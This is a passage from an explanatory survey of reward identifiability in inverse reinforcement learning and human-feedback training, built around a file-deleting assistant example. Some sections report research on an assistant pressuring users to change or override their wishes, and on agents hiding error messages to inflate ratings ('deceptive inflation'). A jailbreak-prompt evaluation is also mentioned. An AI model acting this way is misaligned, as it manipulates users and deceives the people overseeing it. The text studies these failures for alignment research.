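The simplest choice is $v=0$. The reward of each action is then $\lambda$ times the logarithm of how often the agent takes it, which in the example is $-0.11$ for deleting the files and $-2.30$ for leaving them alone. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward function fits any such behaviour perfectly. It describes an agent that ignores the future when it chooses. So on this evidence, someone who puts money away for retirement could be doing it only because they enjoy making deposits.

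*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that potential shaping is also the only ambiguity in much more general settings, apart from rewards for things that never happen. These settings include ones where states and actions vary continuously, as the angle of a steering wheel does. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that richer data of the same kind does not help resolve the ambiguity.

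Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can determine the reward function up to an added constant by seeing the same goals pursued under two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, that differ enough. The value function in each situation is unknown, but both must lead to the same rewards, and in most cases only one solution, up to that constant, satisfies all the equations. The observer can also infer the scale of the rewards from how often the agent makes worse choices, but only if $\lambda$ is known, since doubling both $\lambda$ and every reward would leave the behaviour unchanged.

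Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a test that a computer can run. With $n$ states there are $2n$ unknown values, and the equations must determine all but one, leaving only the harmless constant undetermined. In 100 trials with randomly generated 18-state environments, the equations determined 35 of the 36 values every time. The test also shows that, when everything else is the same, two discount factors are enough only if the actions have sufficiently different consequences.

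Ensuring that the goals are the same is harder. An observer could compare the user with a colleague who has a different computer, but the colleague may want different things. Watching one person in two situations is safer, as long as the person's goals did not change in between.

### Which behaviour reveals the most

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) compare sources of data by what each would leave uncertain even with unlimited data. They then ask whether the remaining ambiguity matters for a particular purpose. For example, someone who only wants to copy the user's best policy doesn't need to know whether the user likes tidy disks or enjoys deleting files.

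For behaviour in a single, fixed environment, the ranking favours agents that make mistakes. It covers the entropy-regularized agent and the similar "Boltzmann-rational" agent, which also chooses better actions more often according to a known formula. For both, the only ambiguity left is potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of the same action while keeping the average constant. An optimal agent leaves open every change that keeps the same actions best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what follows for an observer who stays in the same environment:

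| What the observer sees | Enough to find the best policy? | Enough to rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| How often a noisy agent takes each action | Yes | Yes |
| Every action an optimal agent considers best | Yes | Almost never |
| Only some of the actions it considers best | Not in general | Not in general |

The all-zero reward is a problem in the bottom row because an agent that doesn't care whether the files are deleted may still happen to delete them every time. If the observer knew that the agent sometimes takes each of its equally good actions, constant deletion would show that it does care, which would rule out the all-zero reward.

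An observer who sees only what the agent did, and not what it would have done in other states, learns even less about its goals. An optimal agent may never enter some states, and a wide range of rewards in those states can then fit its behavior. A noisy agent eventually visits every state it can reach, so the observer sees how it acts in those states too.

The noisy agent's advantage depends entirely on the formula for its mistakes. Both models assume that an agent makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, in a precise mathematical pattern that real people may not follow.

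Skalse and Abate show that when the formula is correct and the environment stays the same, any reward function learned from a noisy agent ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, so the leftover ambiguity is harmless. This may partly explain why IRL works for route planning, where roads change little from week to week.

### Moving to a new environment

Often the whole point of learning a reward function is to use it somewhere new. A policy copied from the old computer contains no instructions for an external drive, whereas a reward function assigns a value to archiving. The trouble is that this value may be wrong. The two users who always delete their files show how:

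| | Likes a tidy disk | Enjoys deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the day of deletion | −2 | 7 |
| Reward on each later day | 1 | 0 |
| Total from deleting, discount factor 0.9 | 7 | 7 |
| Total from deleting, discount factor 0.5 | −1 | 7 |
| Reward per deletion if a backup restores the files every night | −2 | 7 |

The discount factor can represent the chance that the user will still have this computer the next day. If that chance falls to 50%, the user who likes a tidy disk no longer finds deletion worth the effort, while the user who enjoys deleting continues. If a backup program restores the files every night, the tidy user stops deleting them, while the other deletes them again every day. An assistant that had learned the second user's reward function while working for the first would keep deleting the files every day, even though its user no longer thought it worthwhile.

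The shaping formula does not cause the nightly deletions, because it adds the extra 9 points only if the files are still gone the next day. On the old computer, the files were always still gone the next day, so the observer could not tell whether the points were for deleting them or for their being gone.

Skalse and Abate prove that this risk is very general. If the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones in even one state, the behaviour in the old environment no longer guarantees that the learned reward function has the right optimal policies. The same holds for almost any change in the discount factor. After either change, reward functions that fit the old behaviour can be 1 apart, the maximum on the paper's distance scale of 0 to 1.

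A small change in the success rate can make a learned reward function badly wrong. Suppose that archiving succeeds 99% of the time, and that the user values success at 1 and failure at 0, for an average of 0.99. A learned reward of −999 for success and 99,000 for failure has the same average, so it fits the same behaviour. If the success rate then falls to 98%, the true average is 0.98 but the learned one is about 1,001. If it rises to 100%, the true average is 1 but the learned one is −999.

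The proof covers the worst case among all conceivable reward functions, including ones nobody holds, such as valuing a failed archive at 99,000 points. An observer who ruled out such rewards in advance would be in much less danger. Skalse and colleagues note that the proof also depends on letting the reward vary with an action's outcome. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the 99,000-point example no longer works, but the nightly backup example still does.

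So the observer has to add assumptions, and these can be wrong without any sign of it in the data. Economists often assume that one action in each state has a known reward. Suppose the observer assumes that doing nothing is always worth zero. This is true for the user who enjoys deleting, but not for the one who likes a tidy disk, who gets a point a day for doing nothing once the files are gone. If the real user likes a tidy disk, the observer will settle on a wrong reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly but gives the wrong prediction about the backup program. Rawat and Rust warn about this kind of error. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers drivers who demonstrate on a test track and a car that must then drive on city streets. There too, the transferred reward is well defined only under such an assumption.

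Some predictions hold whichever reward function the user has. If deleting the files took 12 points of effort instead of 3, the total would drop from 7 to −2 under both reward functions, so both users would leave the files alone. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that whole classes of predictions hold for every reward function that fits the observed behavior.

A stronger assumption has also helped in some cases. Adversarial IRL learns the reward and the shaping term separately. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which the method's designers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A reward learned before the change let the robot develop a new crawling gait, while a robot trained by an imitation method failed completely. The proof behind adversarial IRL holds only if actions have deterministic outcomes and rewards depend on the state alone. It would therefore not cover anyone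 who minds the effort of deleting, since their reward also depends on the action.

### Choosing where to watch

Observing more environments is the more reliable remedy, but it has limits too. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can identify the reward function if some part of the state changes entirely by itself, as the weather does. A user may be happier on sunny days, but their actions can't reveal this preference because they don't affect the weather.

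That gap is often harmless, because an assistant that cannot change the weather has no use for the missing information. In one of Rolland and colleagues' experiments, wind pushed an agent about as it crossed a grid. Watching agents in four different wind patterns was not enough to identify the reward function, but any reward that fitted all four was good enough to find the best policy under new wind patterns.

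In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments for demonstrations. This makes sense when changing the environment takes much less effort than collecting a demonstration. A robotics lab, for example, can easily alter an object's weight but needs a skilled operator for every attempt. Their method cycles through all the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward function, then always picks the one where another demonstration should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. It learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed.

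They also prove that the loss from using the learned reward function in the worst available environment shrinks roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the demonstrator's noise follows the entropy-regularized formula and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For environments outside the available set, part of the error may never shrink. If the assistant can watch the user only on computers without a second drive, it won't learn whether the user would rather archive their files, however carefully it chooses among those computers.

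## Separating what people want from how well they choose

An observer who assumes that people choose well, or err according to a known formula, can badly misjudge what they want if that assumption is false. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who attributed the behaviour to impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant with that belief could delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

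To avoid this, the observer has to work out what the person wants and, at the same time, how those wants turn into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the process that turns wants into actions, including its biases, the planner. Formally, a planner $p$ takes in a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. A planner-reward pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

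Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case for the observer, in which it already knows the person's whole policy and how the environment works, so it can predict every action. It only has to find the right pair of reward function (what the person wants) and planner (how the person chooses actions to get it).

### One habit, five explanations

Suppose a user archives every finished file, whether it is client work or an installer that they could download again in a minute. Here is one sensible account of what the user's options are really worth to them:

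| | Archive | Leave | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client work | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Installers | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The user would be better off deleting the installers but is too afraid of deleting things. Suppose their planner subtracts 0.6 from the value of every deletion and then picks the option that looks best. Deleting an installer is worth 0.5 but looks worth −0.1, so the user archives it instead, which is worth 0.2.

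The behaviour also fits other accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy. For example, a user who wants every file deleted but archives them all out of unbreakable habit fits the observations exactly.

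Three pairs deserve attention because anyone who knows the policy can build them immediately. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

- The indifferent pair is $(p_\pi,0)$. The reward is zero for everything, and the planner $p_\pi$ always returns $\pi$.
- The greedy pair is $(p_g,R_\pi)$. The reward $R_\pi$ is 1 for whatever the user actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
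- The anti-greedy pair is $(-p_g,-R_\pi)$. Archiving now has a reward of −1 and everything else 0, but the planner picks the action with the lowest reward, so the user still archives.

The same trick works on any pair, including the sensible one. Define $-p$ as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(-(-R))=p(R)=\pi.$$

This describes a user who wants the opposite of what the sensible account gives, and who gets their own interests backwards with perfect consistency. All five explanations predict the same behaviour, but an assistant that tried to give the user what they wanted would act differently under each:

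| Explanation | What it would do with client work | What it would do with installers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Archive | Delete |
| Indifferent | Anything | Anything |
| Greedy | Archive | Archive |
| Anti-greedy | Leave or delete | Leave or delete |
| Reversed | Delete | Leave |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage by regret, which is the value of the best policy for a reward function minus the value of the policy that the assistant follows:

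$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)=V^*_R-V^{\pi}_R.$$

They use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved about corrupted reward signals. For any policy the assistant follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Let $R$ be the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. The assistant's regrets under $R$ and $-R$ always add up to that gap, so one of them must be at least half of it.

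If the only options are archiving and deleting, and one is worth 1 and the other −1, the largest possible regret is 2. An assistant that always archives has that regret whenever deleting is the better option. One that tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever option is better, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

This is a worst case, and most people would consider the reversed explanation absurd. But to act on that judgement an observer needs to know how likely each planner is before seeing any behaviour. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

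$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p),$$

and the observations do not supply $P(p)$. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

### Why more observation does not help

Because the observer knew that both users were choosing optimally, plugging in a second drive showed which one wanted disk space and which wanted privacy. Without that knowledge, the observer can always attribute a new action to a new mistake.

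Mathematically, the environment can be part of the state. The user's behavior on every possible computer is then one large policy, and the theorem still applies. If someone removes the second drive and the user starts leaving all the files where they are, both the sensible and the reversed explanation predict that change.

Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, so someone wouldn't acquire a new set of biases with every computer. This excludes planners that change arbitrarily from one case to the next, but it still allows the reversed pair, because the pair's two minus signs cancel in every environment.

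A full policy also covers what the user does under pressure. Suppose an assistant warns the user about their full disk every hour until they delete everything. The user may now want the files gone, or they may still want them and the assistant has overridden that wish. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant which gives even a small probability to the user's wishes having changed may expect to do better by applying the pressure. This is because it can choose to induce a behaviour that would be very easy to reward if the new wish were real and would do little harm if it weren't. If the user is not fully rational, the assistant has a second reason to take control of the user's choices, because it could make them serve the user's original wishes better.

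### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

The usual answer to this kind of result is Occam's razor. Infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. The reversed and indifferent users seem contrived, so one might expect a preference for simplicity to rule them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Suppose the shortest program for any planner-reward pair that fits the user's behaviour is a million characters long. One more instruction applies the planner to the reward to produce the policy, and a few more turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. If these additions take 200 characters, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,200, so all three are very close in complexity to the simplest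 possible explanation. The reversed pair only adds two minus signs to the sensible one, so it is about as complex. In a talk on the result, Armstrong gave "humans are fully rational" as typical of the simplest explanations, though it implies that every decision anyone has ever taken was the best one available.

A program's length depends on the programming language. The argument would fail in a language designed so that "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a billion characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict it to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations that build the degenerate pairs add at most some small number $c$ of characters. How small $c$ must be is a matter of intuition, and what makes a language reasonable is an old open question. In ordinary languages, though, a greedy planner needs little more than a loop and a comparison.

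Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. A penalty for slow programs doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, because it runs as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity also favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, while limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow mixtures, such as a user who is indifferent about some files and greedy about the rest.

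The argument so far shows only that bad explanations are simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is much more complex, partly because a full account of human bias would need so much detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to include the size of that difference and of countless others. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Finally, thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

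These arguments establish that the sensible pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If an exaggerated fear of deletion underlies thousands of a user's choices, a program that contains the fear may well be shorter than one that describes the choices without it. The sensible pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs slightly longer. Even a slight difference can matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program, so twenty extra bits would make it about a million times less likely. Physics seems to have a similar problem, which few physicists worry about. A theory whose initial conditions list everything that will ever happen, and whose laws do nothing, also fits all the evidence.

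The reversed pair is harder to dismiss on grounds of simplicity. A planner that maximises rewards and one that minimises costs take about the same number of characters to write, and which is shorter may depend on a quirk of the language, so a planner's being shorter is not a good reason to think it describes what the user wants.

### What could fill the gap

To choose between the pairs, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as wanting or choosing well that can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann are fairly optimistic that a few weak assumptions, combined with data, would be enough.

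Their main reason for optimism is that people do this all the time. As *Normative assumptions* points out, we constantly infer what others want and how rational they are, and we often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so we must share assumptions that we did not get from watching behaviour. One candidate in that essay is the feeling of regret. If the user says "I should never have kept all those installers", most listeners would take it as a sign that keeping them was a mistake. (Whether a person's answers can really escape the problem is a separate question, since answering is also behaviour.)

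Another possibility is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one very unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code and see whether it used the probabilities or Bob's behaviour. Even then, the observer would have to assume that a variable with a name like "probability of winning" represents what its name suggests. If Alice were human, the observer would first have to find the equivalent variables in her brain.

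We would normally settle the question by watching Alice play other games, especially ones where she knows Bob's cards, but this works only because we already assume she isn't deliberately acting against her own goals.

### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn a person's biases instead of having a programmer specify them. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids with rewarding and unrewarding squares. One was optimal, five had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network modeled how the demonstrator planned. The researchers scored each method by how much of the available reward an agent could collect using the reward function the method inferred.

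| What the method relied on | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assuming that the demonstrator is optimal | 67% |
| Assuming that the demonstrator is noisily rational | 80% |
| Learning the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learning planner and reward together, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learning planner and reward together, with no such start | 3% |

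The last row nearly demonstrates the theorem. Joint learning without an optimal starting point predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves in new mazes better than any other method, even though it had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. Its accuracy was 72%, against 64% for the version with an optimal starting point.

Both successful methods depended on normative assumptions. One assumed that the demonstrator was nearly optimal, and the other that the researchers already knew what the demonstrator wanted in most of the tasks. Their flexibility also reduced performance. With an optimal demonstrator, a learned planner recovered about 87% of the reward, whereas an exact mathematical planner recovered 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, systems would need a middle ground between learning biases and using what psychologists already know about them. Better networks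 may have narrowed that gap since 2019, but they would not remove the need for the assumptions.

A more recent attempt concerns the preferences of AI systems themselves. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used language models' responses in an elicitation task to estimate both their preferences and how well they act on them, then used these estimates to predict the models' choices in economic games. The comparison covered only the final round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. In every game, each model's final-round choices earned it more than the estimates had predicted.

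### Whether human writing supplies the assumptions

Language models may have acquired normative assumptions without anyone trying to write them down. In novels, court reports and advice columns, people often explain what others wanted and where they went wrong. The statement that someone "kept every receipt for thirty years because she was afraid of throwing anything away" contains both a behaviour and a judgement about its planner. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the judgement is data beyond the behaviour itself.

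There is good evidence that models learn to infer what people want from their choices much as people do. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses an experiment in which participants ranked 47 choices between bundles of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. The rankings of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a correlation of 0.97 with the human rankings, and 0.87 when the bundles contained electric shocks instead of sweets.

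The same researchers asked models to predict which of two gambles people would choose, using almost 10,000 problems with known human answers. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option that pays more on average, compared with only 0.48 for people's real choices. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave answers closer to the real human choices than its predictions for people had been.

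Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may be partly responsible, because it removes many of writers' mistakes before publication. But the human participants in the sweets experiment also interpreted others as almost perfectly rational. This weakens the argument from agreement. People may agree about one another's motives because they share a wrong assumption, and a model trained on their writing will reproduce it. For the user who archives everything, that assumption leads to the greedy explanation that the user wants the installers archived.

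Newer models may predict human errors better, and a model could also learn about these errors from psychology textbooks, but it would still have to decide whose judgement to adopt where people disagree about what is rational. Text can therefore supply normative assumptions that rule out the reversed user, since hardly anyone would believe in such a user. Text is less reliable for distinguishing an exaggerated fear of deletion from a real wish to keep things, and an assistant would need to make that distinction more often.

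### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that in general this is not guaranteed. They use a distance between reward functions that is 0 if both rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the orders are opposite. Two unrelated reward functions are usually about 0.5 apart.

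Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and the true figure is 0.91. The observer compares two reward functions that are identical except that the second adds 900 points when the user starts sorting the files and subtracts 1,000 the next day. At 0.90 these changes cancel, because $900-0.90\times1{,}000=0$, so both functions fit the behaviour equally well. At 0.91 the changes total −10 points, which could easily outweigh everything else the user cares about. With larger changes, an even smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect.

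Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or how the environment works, there is no guarantee of a distance below 0.5. This holds for all the standard models of behaviour, including the optimal and noisy agents.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging when measured by this distance. A noisy user who archives 50.1% of the time slightly prefers archiving, and one who archives 49.9% of the time slightly prefers deleting. Their behaviour is almost identical, but their reward functions rank the options in opposite orders. This case is less worrying than it sounds, because neither user cares much which option they get, and the distance ignores the strength of their preferences.

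Some errors are harmless. An observer with the right formula for a noisy agent but the wrong amount of noise will still rank all policies correctly. The theorems about discounting, the environment, and moving to a new environment describe only the worst case. Ruling out rewards such as a 900-point bonus for sorting files might give much better guarantees, provided the true reward function is not excluded.

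Experiments suggest that the damage from a wrong model of the demonstrator depends heavily on the type of error. In Shah and colleagues' grids, assuming that a noisy demonstrator was optimal reduced the share of reward from 91% to 9%. Assuming optimality when the demonstrator was biased but not noisy still gave 83% to 88%, probably because such demonstrators usually ended up at the best square. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of human behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Skalse and Abate recommend that anyone using these methods with real people check the learned reward function carefully and combine behaviour with other sources of data.

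## What preference comparisons leave undetermined

Developers of language models usually ask people to choose between two answers rather than infer a reward function from watching them act. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two responses to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a network that gives every response a score. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly to match the choices.

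Both methods normally assume a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the rewards of two responses, a rater chooses $A$ with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}.$$

If the rewards are equal, the rater chooses $A$ 50% of the time. If $A$'s reward is higher by 1, the rater chooses it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time.

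### When comparisons are enough

The formula also works backwards. If $p$ is the share of choices that go to $A$, then

$$r(A)-r(B)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose raters prefer archiving old files to leaving them alone 75% of the time, and prefer leaving them alone to deleting them 80% of the time. Under the formula, archiving then scores $\log 3\approx1.1$ higher than leaving them alone, which scores $\log 4\approx1.4$ higher than deleting them. Archiving therefore scores about 2.5 higher than deleting, so raters who compare those two directly should choose archiving 92% of the time. If they choose it only 60% of the time, the formula is wrong for these raters.

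*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from a general result proved by Skalse and colleagues. If raters see everything an agent does and follow the formula, unlimited comparisons between all possible courses of events determine the total reward of each one, up to a constant that is the same for all of them. This is enough to find the best policy. The comparisons may not show how the total divides between individual steps, so they can't distinguish a user who likes a tidy disk from one who enjoys deleting files. That doesn't matter as long as the assistant stays in the environment that the raters judged.

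*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that, for language models, preference comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each request. Raters compare two answers to the same request, so adding 5 points to the score of every answer to that request doesn't change which answers they are predicted to prefer. This is harmless too, because the assistant only has to choose among answers to the request it was given.

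As with observed behaviour, we can infer the strength of a preference only because raters sometimes pick the worse response. The ranking of the responses alone would not show whether a tidier disk is worth a 1% risk of losing the files.

### Raters who want different things

The formula gives each response a single reward, as if all the raters wanted the same thing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when raters want different things. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is, what day it is, or which instructions the rater received.

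Take two possible responses to "clear out my old project files". In response $A$, the assistant immediately archives the files on the company's shared drive. In response $B$, it asks the user what they meant. For 70% of users, archiving is what they wanted, and $A$ is better by 1 because it saves them a question. The other 30% wanted the files gone because they contain private material, and for them $B$ is better by 10. The average benefit of $A$ over $B$ is

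$$0.7\times1-0.3\times10=-2.3,$$

so asking is better by 2.3 on average. But if every rater picks the response that suits them, $A$ wins 70% of the comparisons, and the reward model puts it ahead by $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. An assistant trained on that score would archive without asking.

Even if raters make random mistakes, with each following the Bradley-Terry formula for their own rewards, $A$ still wins 51% of the time. A rater who cares ten times as much already chooses $B$ almost every time and has no way to express a stronger preference. *The Sign Estimator* likewise finds that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

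Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no other way of analysing the comparisons solves the problem in general. Suppose the 70% had preferred $A$ by 10 and the 30% had preferred $B$ by only 1. $A$ would then be better by 6.7 on average, but raters who make no mistakes would still produce the same comparisons. An algorithm that uses only the comparisons must give the same answer in both cases, so it gets one wrong, however many comparisons it has. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for anonymous preference data. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that when users differ, it isn't clear that models trained by RLHF or DPO satisfy them even on average.

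The standard method does rank responses by average benefit in some cases, such as when people's departures from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every response. That condition might roughly hold for small differences in taste, but it doesn't hold for the shared drive, where a minority has a strong reason to object to one particular response.

The average is not obviously the right target either. It can favor whoever has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Averaging also requires someone to decide that one user's 10 points and another's 1 point are on the same scale, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

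The paper's example is a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices would teach the chatbot to mention the grant less often. Most students would gain slightly, but some low-income students might never find out how they could afford college.

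### How the comparisons add up

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two responses, a standard reward model with unlimited data ranks them by Borda count, provided that the pairs are chosen at random. A response's Borda count, a score from voting theory, is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the alternatives. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that DPO also ranks responses by Borda count.

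One consequence is that bad responses can affect which good response comes out on top. Suppose the 70% rank archiving first, asking second and any kind of deletion last. The 30% rank asking first, and would prefer even an unrequested deletion to a copy on the shared drive. The developers then add two responses that nobody ranks first:

| Responses that raters compare | Archiving wins | Asking wins |
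|---|---|---|
| Archive, ask | 70% | 30% |
| Archive, ask, delete | 70% | 65% |
| Archive, ask, delete, delete along with the backups | 70% | 77% |

Archiving scores highest in the first two rows and asking scores highest in the last, although no user has changed their mind. In the last row, asking beats archiving only 30% of the time but beats both kinds of deletion every time, for an average of 77%. The outcome therefore depends partly on which responses the developers happened to include. Raters who understood this could also gain by lying. For example, someone who wants archiving to win could claim to prefer deletion to being asked.

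Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the effects of hidden context in a public dataset of conversations with an assistant. Raters were instructed to choose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but a reward model trained on the whole dataset is trained without information about which instruction applied. They tested several reward models on pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and counted how often the harmful response scored higher than the safe one.

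| Training data | Harmful response scores higher | Accuracy at judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 4% | 50% |
| Both, mixed together | 25% | 68% |

Their remedy is a reward model that gives each response a range of scores. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data affects people's choices, but it doesn't show what. When the researchers judged each response by the low end of its range, the harmful response scored higher in only 13% of pairs, and accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower than the standard model's. The ranges still come from comparisons alone, so they depend on assumptions about their shape, and the impossibility proof still applies.

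### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater who looks at an empty folder can't tell whether the assistant archived the files or deleted them. Lang and colleagues consider an agent that knows everything it did and a rater who sees only a log. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and compares two logs, $o$ and $o'$, by the total reward $G$ expected under that belief:

$$P(o\succ o')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbb{E}[G\mid o]-\mathbb{E}[G\mid o'])}}.$$

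Standard training treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it teaches the agent to do whatever looks best in the log.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent must install software for a graphics card. The installation may fail, and the agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log contains no message about the software, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Suppose a failed attempt is worth −5 and not trying is worth 0. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure will rate a log with no message at −0.5, compared with −5 for a log with a visible error. By hiding the error, the agent gains 4.5 points in training, although the user is no better off. They call this deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates the result more than they would if the agent followed the best policy.

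A suspicious rater causes the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a rater who assumes silence means the agent skipped the job will rate it poorly. The agent then learns to print long logs that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole one-hour meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if training on such choices produces a policy worse than the best one, and the best one scores lower in training than the learned policy, then the learned policy must have at least one of these two faults.

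Even if developers knew exactly what each rater believed and corrected for it, the rater's choices might not determine the rewards. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that it did. If success is worth 10 normally and 8 with the messages suppressed, the rater values the log at $0.9\times10+0.1\times8=9.8$. Rewards of 0 normally and 98 with the messages suppressed give the same average and therefore the same choices, but they describe someone who badly wants error messages suppressed. More comparisons between logs would not rule these rewards out, however many were collected. In general, besides the harmless option of adding the same constant to every reward, the comparisons leave open any change in the rewards that keeps all of the rater's averages the same.

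Lang and colleagues prove that when there are no such changes, as in the example with the long logs, a small error in the developers' picture of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred rewards. For behaviour, by contrast, Skalse and Abate found that a tiny mistake about the discount factor could cause a large error. Lang and colleagues also simulated four cases in which standard training had failed to find the best policy. Taking the rater's beliefs into account fixed three of them. The fourth failed because of the remaining ambiguity, which was also present in one of the three successes, so the researchers attributed that success to luck.

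### One choice from each of many raters

In the shared-drive example, knowing that the users fall into two groups would let an assistant treat them differently, or at least avoid the response that badly harms one group. But the raters are often anonymous, and each may answer only a few questions. Chidambaram and colleagues ask whether the comparisons can reveal the groups when infinitely many raters each make a single choice.

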